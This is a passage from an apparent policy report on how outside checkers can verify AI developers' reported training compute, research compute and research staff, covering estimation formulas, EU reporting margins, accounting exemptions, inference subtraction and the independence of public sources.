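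Meta published a figure of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. This matches the first estimate, but the match is only weak evidence that the figure is right, because Meta probably used the same formula. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, but only Meta knows how many tokens it used in training. The hardware estimate could be a better independent check, because if a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider could confirm the chip-hours.

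Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the first formula should count only those. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate, using 37 billion parameters, is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give an estimate 18 times as high.

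### How accurate outside estimates are

In *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method, which usually requires guessing utilisation. The guide gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large training runs. For Llama 3.1 405B, that range would produce compute estimates from 13% below Meta's figure to 45% above it.

The same guess works less well for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million hours of pretraining on H800 chips, which have the same rated speed as H100s. Assuming the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their rated 16-bit speed gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the right answer. But DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, and a checker who used the 8-bit speed for that reason would get an estimate 1.7 to 2.9 times too high.

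Both examples are easy cases because the developers disclosed the chip-hours, which many developers don't do. Ríos and colleagues looked at nearly 4,000 of the most downloaded open models and found no information about the training chips for at least 40% of them. They also note that Epoch AI's database lists the training hardware for only 38% of its closed models.

Epoch AI labels each record by how far off it might be, and treats the ranges as 90% confidence intervals:

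| Label | Range | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Figures reported directly, or only utilisation guessed |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Some important details unclear |
| Speculative | Within a factor of about 30 | Training time and hardware both largely guessed |

Epoch AI's confidence label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more reliable than the label implies. Epoch AI's example of a Speculative estimate is the one for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), which relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Closed models that disclose as little would normally get the same label. A Speculative estimate of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is consistent with a true value anywhere from about $6 \times 10^{23}$ to $6 \times 10^{26}$, so a developer could report a tenth of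 the true figure and still be well inside the range.

Whether these ranges are the right width is hard to check. The best test would compare an outside estimate of a model's compute with a figure the developer disclosed afterward, but developers of closed models rarely disclose one. Outside estimates of chip counts have been tested this way, including the early estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which was 1.8 times Amazon's own figure. An estimate for a single closed model relies on even less information.

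When almost nothing is known about the hardware or the data, Epoch AI can estimate a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores. It takes models with known compute, fits a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and uses the curves to find the compute that matches the closed model's scores. Outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves, so the evidence needn't come from the developer. But the method assumes that the closed developer gets about as much performance from each FLOP as the developers of the comparison models do. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI tried to reduce this problem by comparing them only with models roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more so.

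### The European Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either of the two standard methods. The developer must document its assumptions, and the true figure must, in its best judgement, be within 30% of the figure it reports. If Meta reported $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the true figure could be from about $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ to $4.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The hardware estimate for Llama falls inside that range.

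A 30% margin is reasonable for a developer that has its own logs, but a checker without them would struggle to enforce it. As the Llama example shows, uncertainty about utilisation alone could make the checker's estimate differ from an honest report by more than 30%. The margin matters most near a legal threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer that honestly estimated $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold but still within the margin.

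### Why two honest counts can differ

Developers can also disagree about what belongs in the count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include almost all the computing that a developer does to produce a model. The Commission starts from a similarly broad rule, that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but then allows several exceptions:

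| Activity | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Count | May leave out |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Count | May leave out |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Count, with some grey areas | May leave out |
| Tests of the model's capabilities | Count | May leave out |
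| Tests done only to reduce risks to society | May leave out | May leave out |

Repeated calculation alone can cause a large difference between two compute figures for the same model. Training normally stores the intermediate results of each prediction to use when adjusting the parameters. To save memory, a developer can discard these results and calculate them again. If it repeats the whole prediction step, training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, a third more. A developer that left out the repeated calculation and a checker who measured every operation on the chips could both be right and still differ by more than the Commission's margin.

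Failed runs are harder to classify. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best, or abandon a run and return to an earlier copy. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used on these discarded branches because they were part of the process that produced the final model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. The Commission's list does not mention discarded branches, but it exempts work that improves a model only through what people learn from that work.

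The Commission's rule is stricter for synthetic data, which AI models generate for use in training. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) raises a similar issue. In this later stage of training, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, the total is about 26 FLOP per parameter for each training token. A developer that applied the standard formula to training tokens alone would count only 6 of those, although the Commission's broad rule should cover the other 20.

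In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Casper and colleagues criticise DeepSeek for omitting the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned, when it put V3's direct cost at less than \$6 million. A teacher's cost should be counted, but R1 may not have been the largest omission. DeepSeek later said that turning V3's base model into R1 had cost only about \$294,000, and V3's technical report had already stated that the \$6 million excluded earlier research and experiments.

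Together, these choices can change the reported total substantially. Suppose a developer uses, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.0 for the main run, 0.4 for private synthetic data, 0.8 for RL, 0.6 for an abandoned branch and 2.0 for a teacher model. Under the Commission's guidelines it could probably report 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the broader principles it would report 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 62% more. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that explains every estimate and exemption. This seems the best solution, because a checker could then add up the items under either set of rules and test each one separately.

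### Pretraining loss as a consistency check

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a new kind of evidence about their models. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. A lower loss means better predictions. For example, if a model gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to two correct tokens, its loss on them is about 0.46.

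In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) disclosed the losses of 13 OpenAI models as a first step towards shared safety standards. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

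A model's loss could help check its reported compute, because loss falls fairly predictably as compute rises if the developer keeps the same training method. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small AI company, reported losses on a test set of private code of 0.222 bits per byte with about $10^{22}$ FLOP, 0.202 with $10^{23}$ and 0.194 with $10^{24}$. If Magic used the same method for another model and reported $10^{23}$ FLOP but a loss of 0.194, a checker should ask whether the compute figure was ten times too low.

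The check is not very precise. Between Magic's two largest runs, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 0.008, so an error of 0.002 in the measured loss would change the implied compute by a factor of about 1.8. OpenAI's chart also plots loss against date. A checker would need the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which Raschka would like to see too.

Changes in method cause much larger errors. Magic says it matched the loss of DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about 50 times less compute. Inferring Magic's compute from DeepSeek's results would therefore overestimate it about 50-fold. The factor ranges from 45 on research papers to 127 on maths problems. In small experiments, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better models had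 made it 3.7 times more efficient. So the recent acceleration at OpenAI could reflect more compute, better data or better methods. If OpenAI had reported flat training compute over the same months, the loss figures would be a good reason to ask for an explanation, but they wouldn't show that the report was false.

Loss also gives no information about RL compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the improvement came from RL. A developer could therefore greatly understate its RL compute without contradicting its loss figures.

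Both companies measured their own models, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without access to the base models and the test data. A developer that wanted to hide compute could report a worse loss than it achieved, or leave its best model off the chart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's test set is small and that companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Measuring loss per byte of text, as Magic does, removes the tokenization problem. An independent tester could provide much better evidence by running the base model on text the developer had never seen.

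### What a correct figure leaves out

With enough access, a checker could test a single training run quite thoroughly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests repeating part of a declared run in a data center that both sides trust. If the repeated part produced the same results and took the expected number of chip-hours, the checker could be fairly confident about the rest of the run.

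Even so, the run may be a small part of what the developer's chips did. A fleet of 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's would use 3.5% of them. If the developer used 400 million chip-hours for research and reported 300 million, its research total would be 25% too low even if its figure for the run were correct. To rule this out, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of everything its chips do and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. Here, the register would have to account for the other 845 million chip-hours.

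## Estimating how much compute and staff go to research

Without a register of what every chip did, a checker has to infer how a developer divided its compute. Evidence of the total helps little, because a chip can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon while its serial number, rental contract and electricity meter stay the same. If a cloud provider confirms that a developer had 500,000 chips all year, research can't have used more than that, but it could have used 100,000 or 400,000.

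More detailed power readings might eventually help distinguish one kind of work from another. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists predicting the power use of a given AI workload as a problem researchers still need to solve.

### Subtracting external inference

External inference leaves more outside evidence than research does, because customers pay for it, often at published prices. A checker can estimate the compute used to serve customers and treat the rest as research compute:

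$$\text{research compute} = \text{total compute} - \text{external inference}$$

The simplest version works in dollars. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, Anthropic had \$33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and \$18.8 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense, which covers more than serving customers. To divide that expense, a checker needs to know how much Anthropic spent on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. The answer depends heavily on the assumption:

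| Assumed serving cost, as a share of revenue | External inference | Share of compute expense | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | \$8.3 billion | 44% | \$10.5 billion |
| 35% | \$11.6 billion | 62% | \$7.2 billion |
| 45% | \$15.0 billion | 80% | \$3.8 billion |

Applying one developer's ratio of serving cost to revenue to another can give an impossible result. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent \$34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that OpenAI had about \$13 billion of revenue in 2025. Its compute spending that year was \$16.3 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. That implies a serving cost of about \$8 billion, or 62% of revenue. At the same ratio, Anthropic would have spent \$20.7 billion on serving customers, which is more than its total compute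 and infrastructure expense.

Using last year's ratio is almost as risky, because the ratio can change quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows \$8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between them, from \$1.16 billion to \$16.29 billion, while its compute expense grew less than fourfold, from \$2.33 billion to \$8.95 billion. If serving customers cost 35% of revenue in both periods, its share of compute expense rose from 17% to 64%.

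The ratio of a developer's revenue to its compute expense can fall for reasons other than a shift towards research. Anthropic's ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, and Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to \$5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about \$600 million between the two quarters. A checker who assumed that each dollar of revenue still needed the same amount of compute would have underestimated external inference by about 3% from the price cuts alone.

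Published accounts can narrow the range if they show the cost of serving customers separately. OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which leaked to the press, list cost of revenue separately. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received about 81% of that cost and close to half of all OpenAI's spending. However, a company's management decides what to include in cost of revenue and could, for example, record the cost of serving free users as marketing.

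### Working from tokens instead of dollars

A checker can also use a developer's revenue and prices to estimate how many tokens its customers used, then estimate how much arithmetic those tokens required. Anthropic charges \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens for its Sonnet 5.5 model. Suppose another developer charges the same prices and earns \$1.8 billion in a month, and its customers send four input tokens for every output token. The average price is \$3.60 per million tokens, so customers used about $5 \times 10^{14}$ tokens.

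At about 2 FLOP per parameter, a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would need this much arithmetic for the month:

$$2 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{14}) = 2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

At 10% utilisation, one H100 performs about $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in 30 days, so serving these customers would take about 390,000 H100e.

For a closed model, nearly every figure in the calculation is a guess. Halving the assumed parameter count or doubling the assumed utilisation halves the estimate. If customers send nine input tokens per output token instead of four, the average price falls to \$2.80 and the estimate rises by 29%. Developers' discounts for reused inputs and for work that can wait also lower the average price.

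Compute used by subscribers is even harder to estimate, because a customer who pays \$20 a month might send two questions or two thousand. Subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Free users bring in no subscription fees, which matters a lot for a company like OpenAI, with around a billion users. For both groups, a checker would need usage data from the developer or from someone who measures its traffic.

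### The error in what is left

Subtraction makes the relative error larger, because the remainder is smaller than the total but carries the errors of both estimates. Let $T$ be the total and $I$ the external inference, with relative standard errors $s_T$ and $s_I$. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the relative error of the research estimate is:

$$\frac{\sqrt{(T s_T)^2 + (I s_I)^2}}{T - I}$$

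Suppose a developer has 1.74 million H100e, Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. It reports that 70% of this capacity served external customers, the minimum that the AI Futures Project has suggested, but the true share was 50%. The developer then had 870,000 H100e for research rather than the 522,000 its report implies, so a checker's estimate would on average be 348,000 above the reported figure.

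Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's total corresponds to a standard error of about 17%. An error of 25% for external inference is an assumption, and perhaps an optimistic one given how much the serving cost can vary. With these errors, the standard error of the research estimate, in millions of H100e, is:

$$\sqrt{(1.74 \times 0.17)^2 + (0.87 \times 0.25)^2} \approx 0.37$$

The gap is about 0.95 standard errors. A checker who investigated only gaps of more than two standard errors would usually miss it, even though the developer used two-thirds more compute for research than it reported.

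If the errors are 3% for the total and 10% for external inference, the standard error falls to about 0.10 million H100e. The same gap is then about 3.4 standard errors, so the checker would detect it more than 90% of the time.

Improving only one estimate would not be enough. Even if the checker knew the total exactly, a 25% error in external inference would leave the gap at 1.6 standard errors. If the checker estimated external inference to within 10% but still had a 17% error in the total, the gap would be 1.1 standard errors. Cloud providers' confirmations might reduce the error in the total to 3%. Estimating external inference to within 10% would probably require billing or usage records from the developer and its partners.

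The method is also less accurate when research is a small share of the total, as it would be under a strict limit on research. With the larger pair of errors, the research estimate has a relative error of 42% if external inference is half the total, 81% if it is 70%, and about 280% if it is 90%. So subtraction almost certainly can't show whether a company kept its capabilities research to 5% of compute.

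Errors that affect both estimates can partly cancel. If a checker converts total spending and serving costs to H100e using the same price per chip-hour, a mistake in the price changes both by the same proportion and leaves the share unchanged. It may therefore be better to check a reported share entirely in dollars.

### Shares of what?

An activity's share of spending may differ from its share of arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final training runs do, so the same spending may produce fewer FLOP. Serving customers can also leave chips idle. Suppose a developer uses 70% of its chip-hours for external inference at 15% utilisation and 30% for research at 35%. Multiplying each share by its utilisation gives 10.5% for both, so each activity accounts for half the arithmetic. The developer could truthfully report an external share of either 70%, measured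 in chip-hours, or 50%, measured in arithmetic. A rule that sets a minimum share would have to specify the unit, preferably chip-hours.

Another problem is that subtraction counts idle chips as research. Epoch AI's totals describe the capacity available to each developer, including any that sits idle. If a tenth of the 1.74 million H100e were idle and half served customers, research would use 696,000, but subtraction would give 870,000, which is 25% too high.

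Some external inference also helps research, because a developer could train its next model on logs of customer conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies under its rule agree not to train on customer data. Without such an agreement, a company could honestly meet the 70% minimum and still collect useful training data from the compute it counted as external.

### DeepMind and Meta's AI lab

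For Google and Meta, a checker has to estimate the AI lab's share of the parent company's compute, then try to separate the lab's research from its other work. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of Google's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Meta Superintelligence Labs used between 33% and 80% of Meta's. Both are 90% ranges, and both shares include compute for running finished models as well as for research.

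The DeepMind estimate starts from a statement by Google's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. The officer didn't make clear whether "half" meant power, money or computing speed. Google's cloud business rents chips to outside customers but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI's central guesses are that DeepMind's work used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

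$$0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

Epoch AI assigns DeepMind a fairly low share of the cloud half because Gemini probably had fewer business customers than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and Anthropic probably used less than a million H100e for all its inference. For the other half, one piece of evidence is that Google's parent, Alphabet, spent \$16.76 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's \$19 billion of research and development costs.

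Converting that expense to chips takes more guesswork. If half of it paid for compute at \$1 per H100e-hour, it would cover about 960,000 H100e, or about 480,000 if a quarter did. The expense also includes philanthropy and legal costs, and it may leave out research tied closely to a product.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch AI thinks this fits poorly with the finance chief's statement, because training doesn't belong in the cloud half. Training would therefore take up 80% of the other half, leaving only 10% of Google's compute for search, advertising, the consumer version of Gemini and everything else.

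At Meta, the main competing use of compute is recommending posts and advertisements. Early in 2025, before it began hiring heavily for the new lab, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes these recommendation systems. The lab could still have received more than half of Meta's AI spending, because some of the core business's share may have had nothing to do with AI. If the core business took 51% of capital spending, and that included 30% unrelated to AI, recommendation systems might have received only 21%. That would be 30% of Meta's AI spending, leaving 70% for the lab.

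Other evidence suggests that the lab's share of Meta's compute is near half. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Meta also said it would train its leading models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI compute in 2024. That gives a rough lower limit for the lab's share that year, although the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used only 32,000 chips.

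Epoch AI calls its Meta range "vibe-sy" and says its DeepMind estimate involves significant guesswork, and both descriptions are fair. If Meta reported that its lab had 40% of the company's compute when the truth was 70%, Epoch AI's range couldn't expose the error because it includes both figures. Companies presumably know how much compute their labs get, and could help by reporting it separately.

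### Counting research staff

Headcount might seem easier to check because people are easier to identify than computing jobs. Chan and colleagues consider it one of the more feasible measures for outsiders to estimate from public sources. But how accurate the main sources are for AI developers seems to be an open question, so their errors are easier to describe than to quantify:

| Source | Best use | Main errors |
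|---|---|---|
| Payroll and tax records | Total employees | Miss contractors; may not show who does research |
| Professional profiles | Job titles and moves between companies | Missing or outdated profiles; vague titles |
| Job postings | Where a company wants to grow | Unfilled jobs; several hires from one posting; no departures |
| Research spending | Rough size of the effort | Mixes pay with compute, data and other costs |

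Payroll and tax records should give the number of employees almost exactly, and a regulator could ask the tax authority to confirm it. The number of researchers is harder to verify. For example, a company with 5,000 employees might have 1,000 with research titles and 1,500 engineers who maintain both training systems and products. It could report anywhere from 1,000 to 2,500 research staff, all of them real employees, depending on how it classifies the engineers.

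Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI couldn't use this to estimate the lab's total compute because it didn't know whom Meta counts as a researcher, or whether the compute included large training runs. A regulator would have to define "researcher" and then check what a sample of employees actually do.

Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, give outsiders more detail but leave some people out. A checker can estimate how many by comparing two lists, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose 800 people list research jobs at a company on their profiles, 300 appear as authors of its technical papers, and 240 are on both lists. The profiles include 80% of the authors, so if they cover other researchers equally well, the total is:

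$$\frac{800 \times 300}{240} = 1{,}000$$

The estimate will be too low if people who publish are more likely to keep a public profile, which seems plausible. Staff on secret projects may appear on neither list. Outdated profiles make the estimate too high by including people who have left.

Job postings show changes sooner. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which could show, for example, that a company had stopped advertising research jobs. But postings are poor evidence of staff numbers. If a company posts 200 research jobs, fills 120 and loses 50 researchers, its research staff grows by 70, but an outsider would see only the 200 postings.

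Research spending gives the loosest estimate. According to Epoch AI, about \$8 billion of the \$19 billion OpenAI spent on research in 2025 went to compute, which leaves \$11 billion for staff, data and everything else. If half of that went to researchers, it would cover 2,750 people at an average cost of \$2 million each, or 5,500 at \$1 million. The average is hard to guess because the cost of stock awards can rise with the company's value even if nobody new joins.

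### Why staff numbers may stop predicting research

A checker can use headcount to test reported research compute only if compute per researcher is stable, and it probably isn't. If a developer had 1,000 researchers and 500,000 H100e of research compute last year and has 1,200 researchers this year, a stable ratio would imply 600,000 H100e. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If research kept the same share of that compute, compute per researcher would have doubled each year even if research staff had doubled too.

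Automation makes the problem worse because AI agents can do research but don't appear on the payroll. Chan and colleagues note that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, day and night, as long as there was compute to run them. Companies might then employ fewer human researchers, or have their researchers spend more time checking the agents' work.

Estimating research output from headcount using an old ratio could give a figure that is far too low. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI agents that do as much research as another 250 people, so its total output equals the work of 1,250 people, or 1.25 per researcher. A year later it has 900 researchers, and its agents do as much as 3,600 people, for a total of 4,500. Headcount has fallen by 10% while research output has grown 3.6-fold. Applying the old ratio to the new headcount would give 1,125, a quarter of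 the true figure.

Real research may not speed up this much. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that limited compute for experiments and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow it down. But developers are trying to speed it up. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. It also reports that the filing warns Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

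An outdated ratio of compute to researchers is most harmful when it makes a false report look accurate. If the developer with 1,200 researchers reported 600,000 H100e of research compute but actually used 1.5 million, mostly to run agents, its report would still match the figure expected from its headcount. Checkers should therefore recalculate the ratio from recent, tested data and should not treat a match with headcount as strong evidence. The separate figure for internal inference that Chan and colleagues propose would also help.

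### What only internal records can show

Suppose an AI agent runs inside a developer for six hours and rewrites some code. The code might belong to the billing system or to the software that trains the next model. Both jobs could use the same model on the same chips, and no chip seller, cloud provider or utility would normally know the difference. A checker with inside access could look at several kinds of record:

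| Question | Internal record |
|---|---|
| Who started the job? | Scheduling logs, with the team and budget code |
| Did it serve a customer? | Request logs, matched to customer accounts and invoices |
| Was an agent doing research? | The agent's instructions, code changes and experiment results |
| Did customer data go into training? | Records of where each training dataset came from |

These records would allow a test of details that is far stronger than subtraction. In the earlier example, the developer reported 70% external inference when the truth was 50%, so two-sevenths of the chip-hours it labelled external were really research. If a checker picked ten of those chip-hours at random and tried to trace each to a real customer, the chance of finding at least one false label would be:

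$$1 - (5/7)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

The test depends on complete logs and on a checker who can recognise a genuine customer. A developer could set up an affiliate that pays invoices and sends back the results. Free users have no invoices, so the checker would have to sample their accounts in another way.

Even with every record available, some work would be hard to classify as research or not. An agent that reduces the compute needed to run a model helps to serve customers, but it also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some trial and error, to decide whether an AI system's activity counts as AI research and development. Auditors would need written rules for mixed cases, or two of them could calculate different research shares from the same logs.

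Since a developer could alter its own logs, a checker would also want evidence that is harder to change. Baker and colleagues describe chips that record traces of their own activity and devices that intercept the data passing between chips, so that a checker can compare both with the declared work. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or still needs testing against people trying to defeat it. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, and they suit this problem well because the people who run the experiments know the purpose of each one. How well these methods would work depends on how many employees know about a false report and how many of them would keep quiet.

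## Judging whether sources are independent and resolving disagreements

Using several sources helps only if one can be right when another is wrong. Many public figures for AI developers' compute came from the developers themselves, by way of a press report or an analyst's model. Such a figure looks like outside evidence, but using it to check the developer's report is circular.

### Tracing figures to their origin

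Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025 starts from OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts. If the true figure were 2.5 gigawatts, the estimate would be about a quarter too low, and it would agree with an OpenAI report that was too low by the same amount. The estimate is still useful for comparing OpenAI with its rivals, but using it to test OpenAI's report would be the circular auditing that the PCAOB proposed to ban.

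The estimate from OpenAI's spending, 1.64 million H100e, is less independent than it looks, because OpenAI may have been the source of the press reports that gave the spending figure. The two estimates are also not independent of each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) interprets 1.9 gigawatts as IT power partly because the result then agrees better with the spending estimate. That is a sensible way to interpret an ambiguous statement, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence that either estimate is right.

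The usual figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, also comes from OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI sent investors a memo comparing its own capacity with its estimate of Anthropic's, as Tae Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Quartz (2026) describes the memo as an argument that OpenAI had a structural lead, made while both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI therefore had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and presumably couldn't see Anthropic's bills or meters. Epoch AI allows for this with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. If OpenAI's estimate is biased, it is probably too low, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic had at least 1.4 gigawatts than that it had at most 1.4.

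Some later articles obscure where the number came from. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* attributes the 1.4-gigawatt figure to Anthropic itself, and Futurism's *Bragging Rights* states it as fact. A checker who collected these articles might think that Anthropic had confirmed its rival's estimate, but they all trace back to one memo.

The figure of \$6.8 billion for Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending comes from The Information, a technology news site. The same outlet also published a figure for Anthropic's total 2025 costs, which Epoch AI traces to Anthropic's own "optimistic" projections from December 2025. If the \$6.8 billion has a similar origin, it is Anthropic's own number and partly a forecast.

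22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated from Anthropic's compute deals that Anthropic had 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, though it acknowledged that its timing could be imprecise. This is 43% above OpenAI's estimate. The two would agree if 22V Research meant facility power, OpenAI meant IT power and the average PUE was about 1.4, but neither makes clear which kind of power it meant.

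| Figure | Likely origin | Use in testing a report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 1.9 GW | OpenAI | Can't test OpenAI's report |
| Anthropic's 1.4 GW | OpenAI's estimate of a rival | Can test Anthropic's report, with a wide margin |
| OpenAI's \$16.3 billion of compute spending | Press reports, perhaps from company sources | Find the original source first |
| Anthropic's \$6.8 billion of compute spending | Press reports, perhaps from company projections | Find the original source first |
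| Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI | Microsoft's accounts | Can test OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |
| Capacity of Anthropic's Indiana campus | Mostly evidence about the site | Can set a minimum for Anthropic's total |

Outside documents can also become less independent if they pass through the developer before reaching the checker. For example, a developer that forwards a cloud provider's invoice as an electronic file could have edited it first. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) require auditors to evaluate the reliability of this kind of information for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For an important invoice, the safest test would be to get a second copy directly from the provider.

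### Financial ties between developers and suppliers

The companies best placed to confirm a developer's compute often own part of it:

| Supplier | Stake | Business ties |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring; later funding may have reduced this | \$10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026 |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic, projected after its share offering | One of Anthropic's main cloud providers |
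| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic, projected after its share offering | Anthropic has committed at least \$121.3 billion for hosting |
| Nvidia | Agreed in November 2025 to invest up to \$10 billion in Anthropic; has also invested in OpenAI | Sells chips to the cloud providers that serve both |

The projections for Amazon and Google come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), and Sacra is the source for the hosting commitment. Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes holders of non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners".

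A supplier can have a financial interest in a developer's compute figure even without voting rights in the developer. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded \$16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of \$965 billion, a 10% fall in its value would cost Amazon about \$14 billion. Amazon would therefore have a reason to give a low figure for Anthropic's compute if a regulator were about to penalise Anthropic for exceeding a compute limit, and a high one if Anthropic wanted to impress investors with the size of its fleet.

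Ordinary sales can create the same problem. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue in the September quarter. Prior (2026) reports that OpenAI also owed Microsoft \$6.0 billion at the end of June. A penalty that damaged OpenAI's business could leave Microsoft with unpaid bills and unused data centers.

However, these suppliers are all listed companies, so they must publish audited accounts, and they and their executives can be sued or prosecuted for misleading investors. Microsoft would therefore take a large risk if it invented or hid billions of dollars of revenue to help OpenAI. Epoch AI is relatively confident in its estimates for xAI's Colossus sites partly because SpaceX, which owns them, now makes specific statements about them as a public company.

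But the accounts are meant to protect the supplier's investors, and an error too small to matter to those investors may still matter for estimating compute. Microsoft's revenue for the September quarter was roughly \$91 billion, so its auditors might accept an error of \$500 million, or about 0.5%. At \$2 an hour, that would rent about 114,000 H100e for the whole quarter. The accounts also give dollars rather than chips. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in its last fiscal year, \$24.1 billion, included payments under a revenue-sharing agreement, so a checker who treated all of it as compute would overestimate what OpenAI rented.

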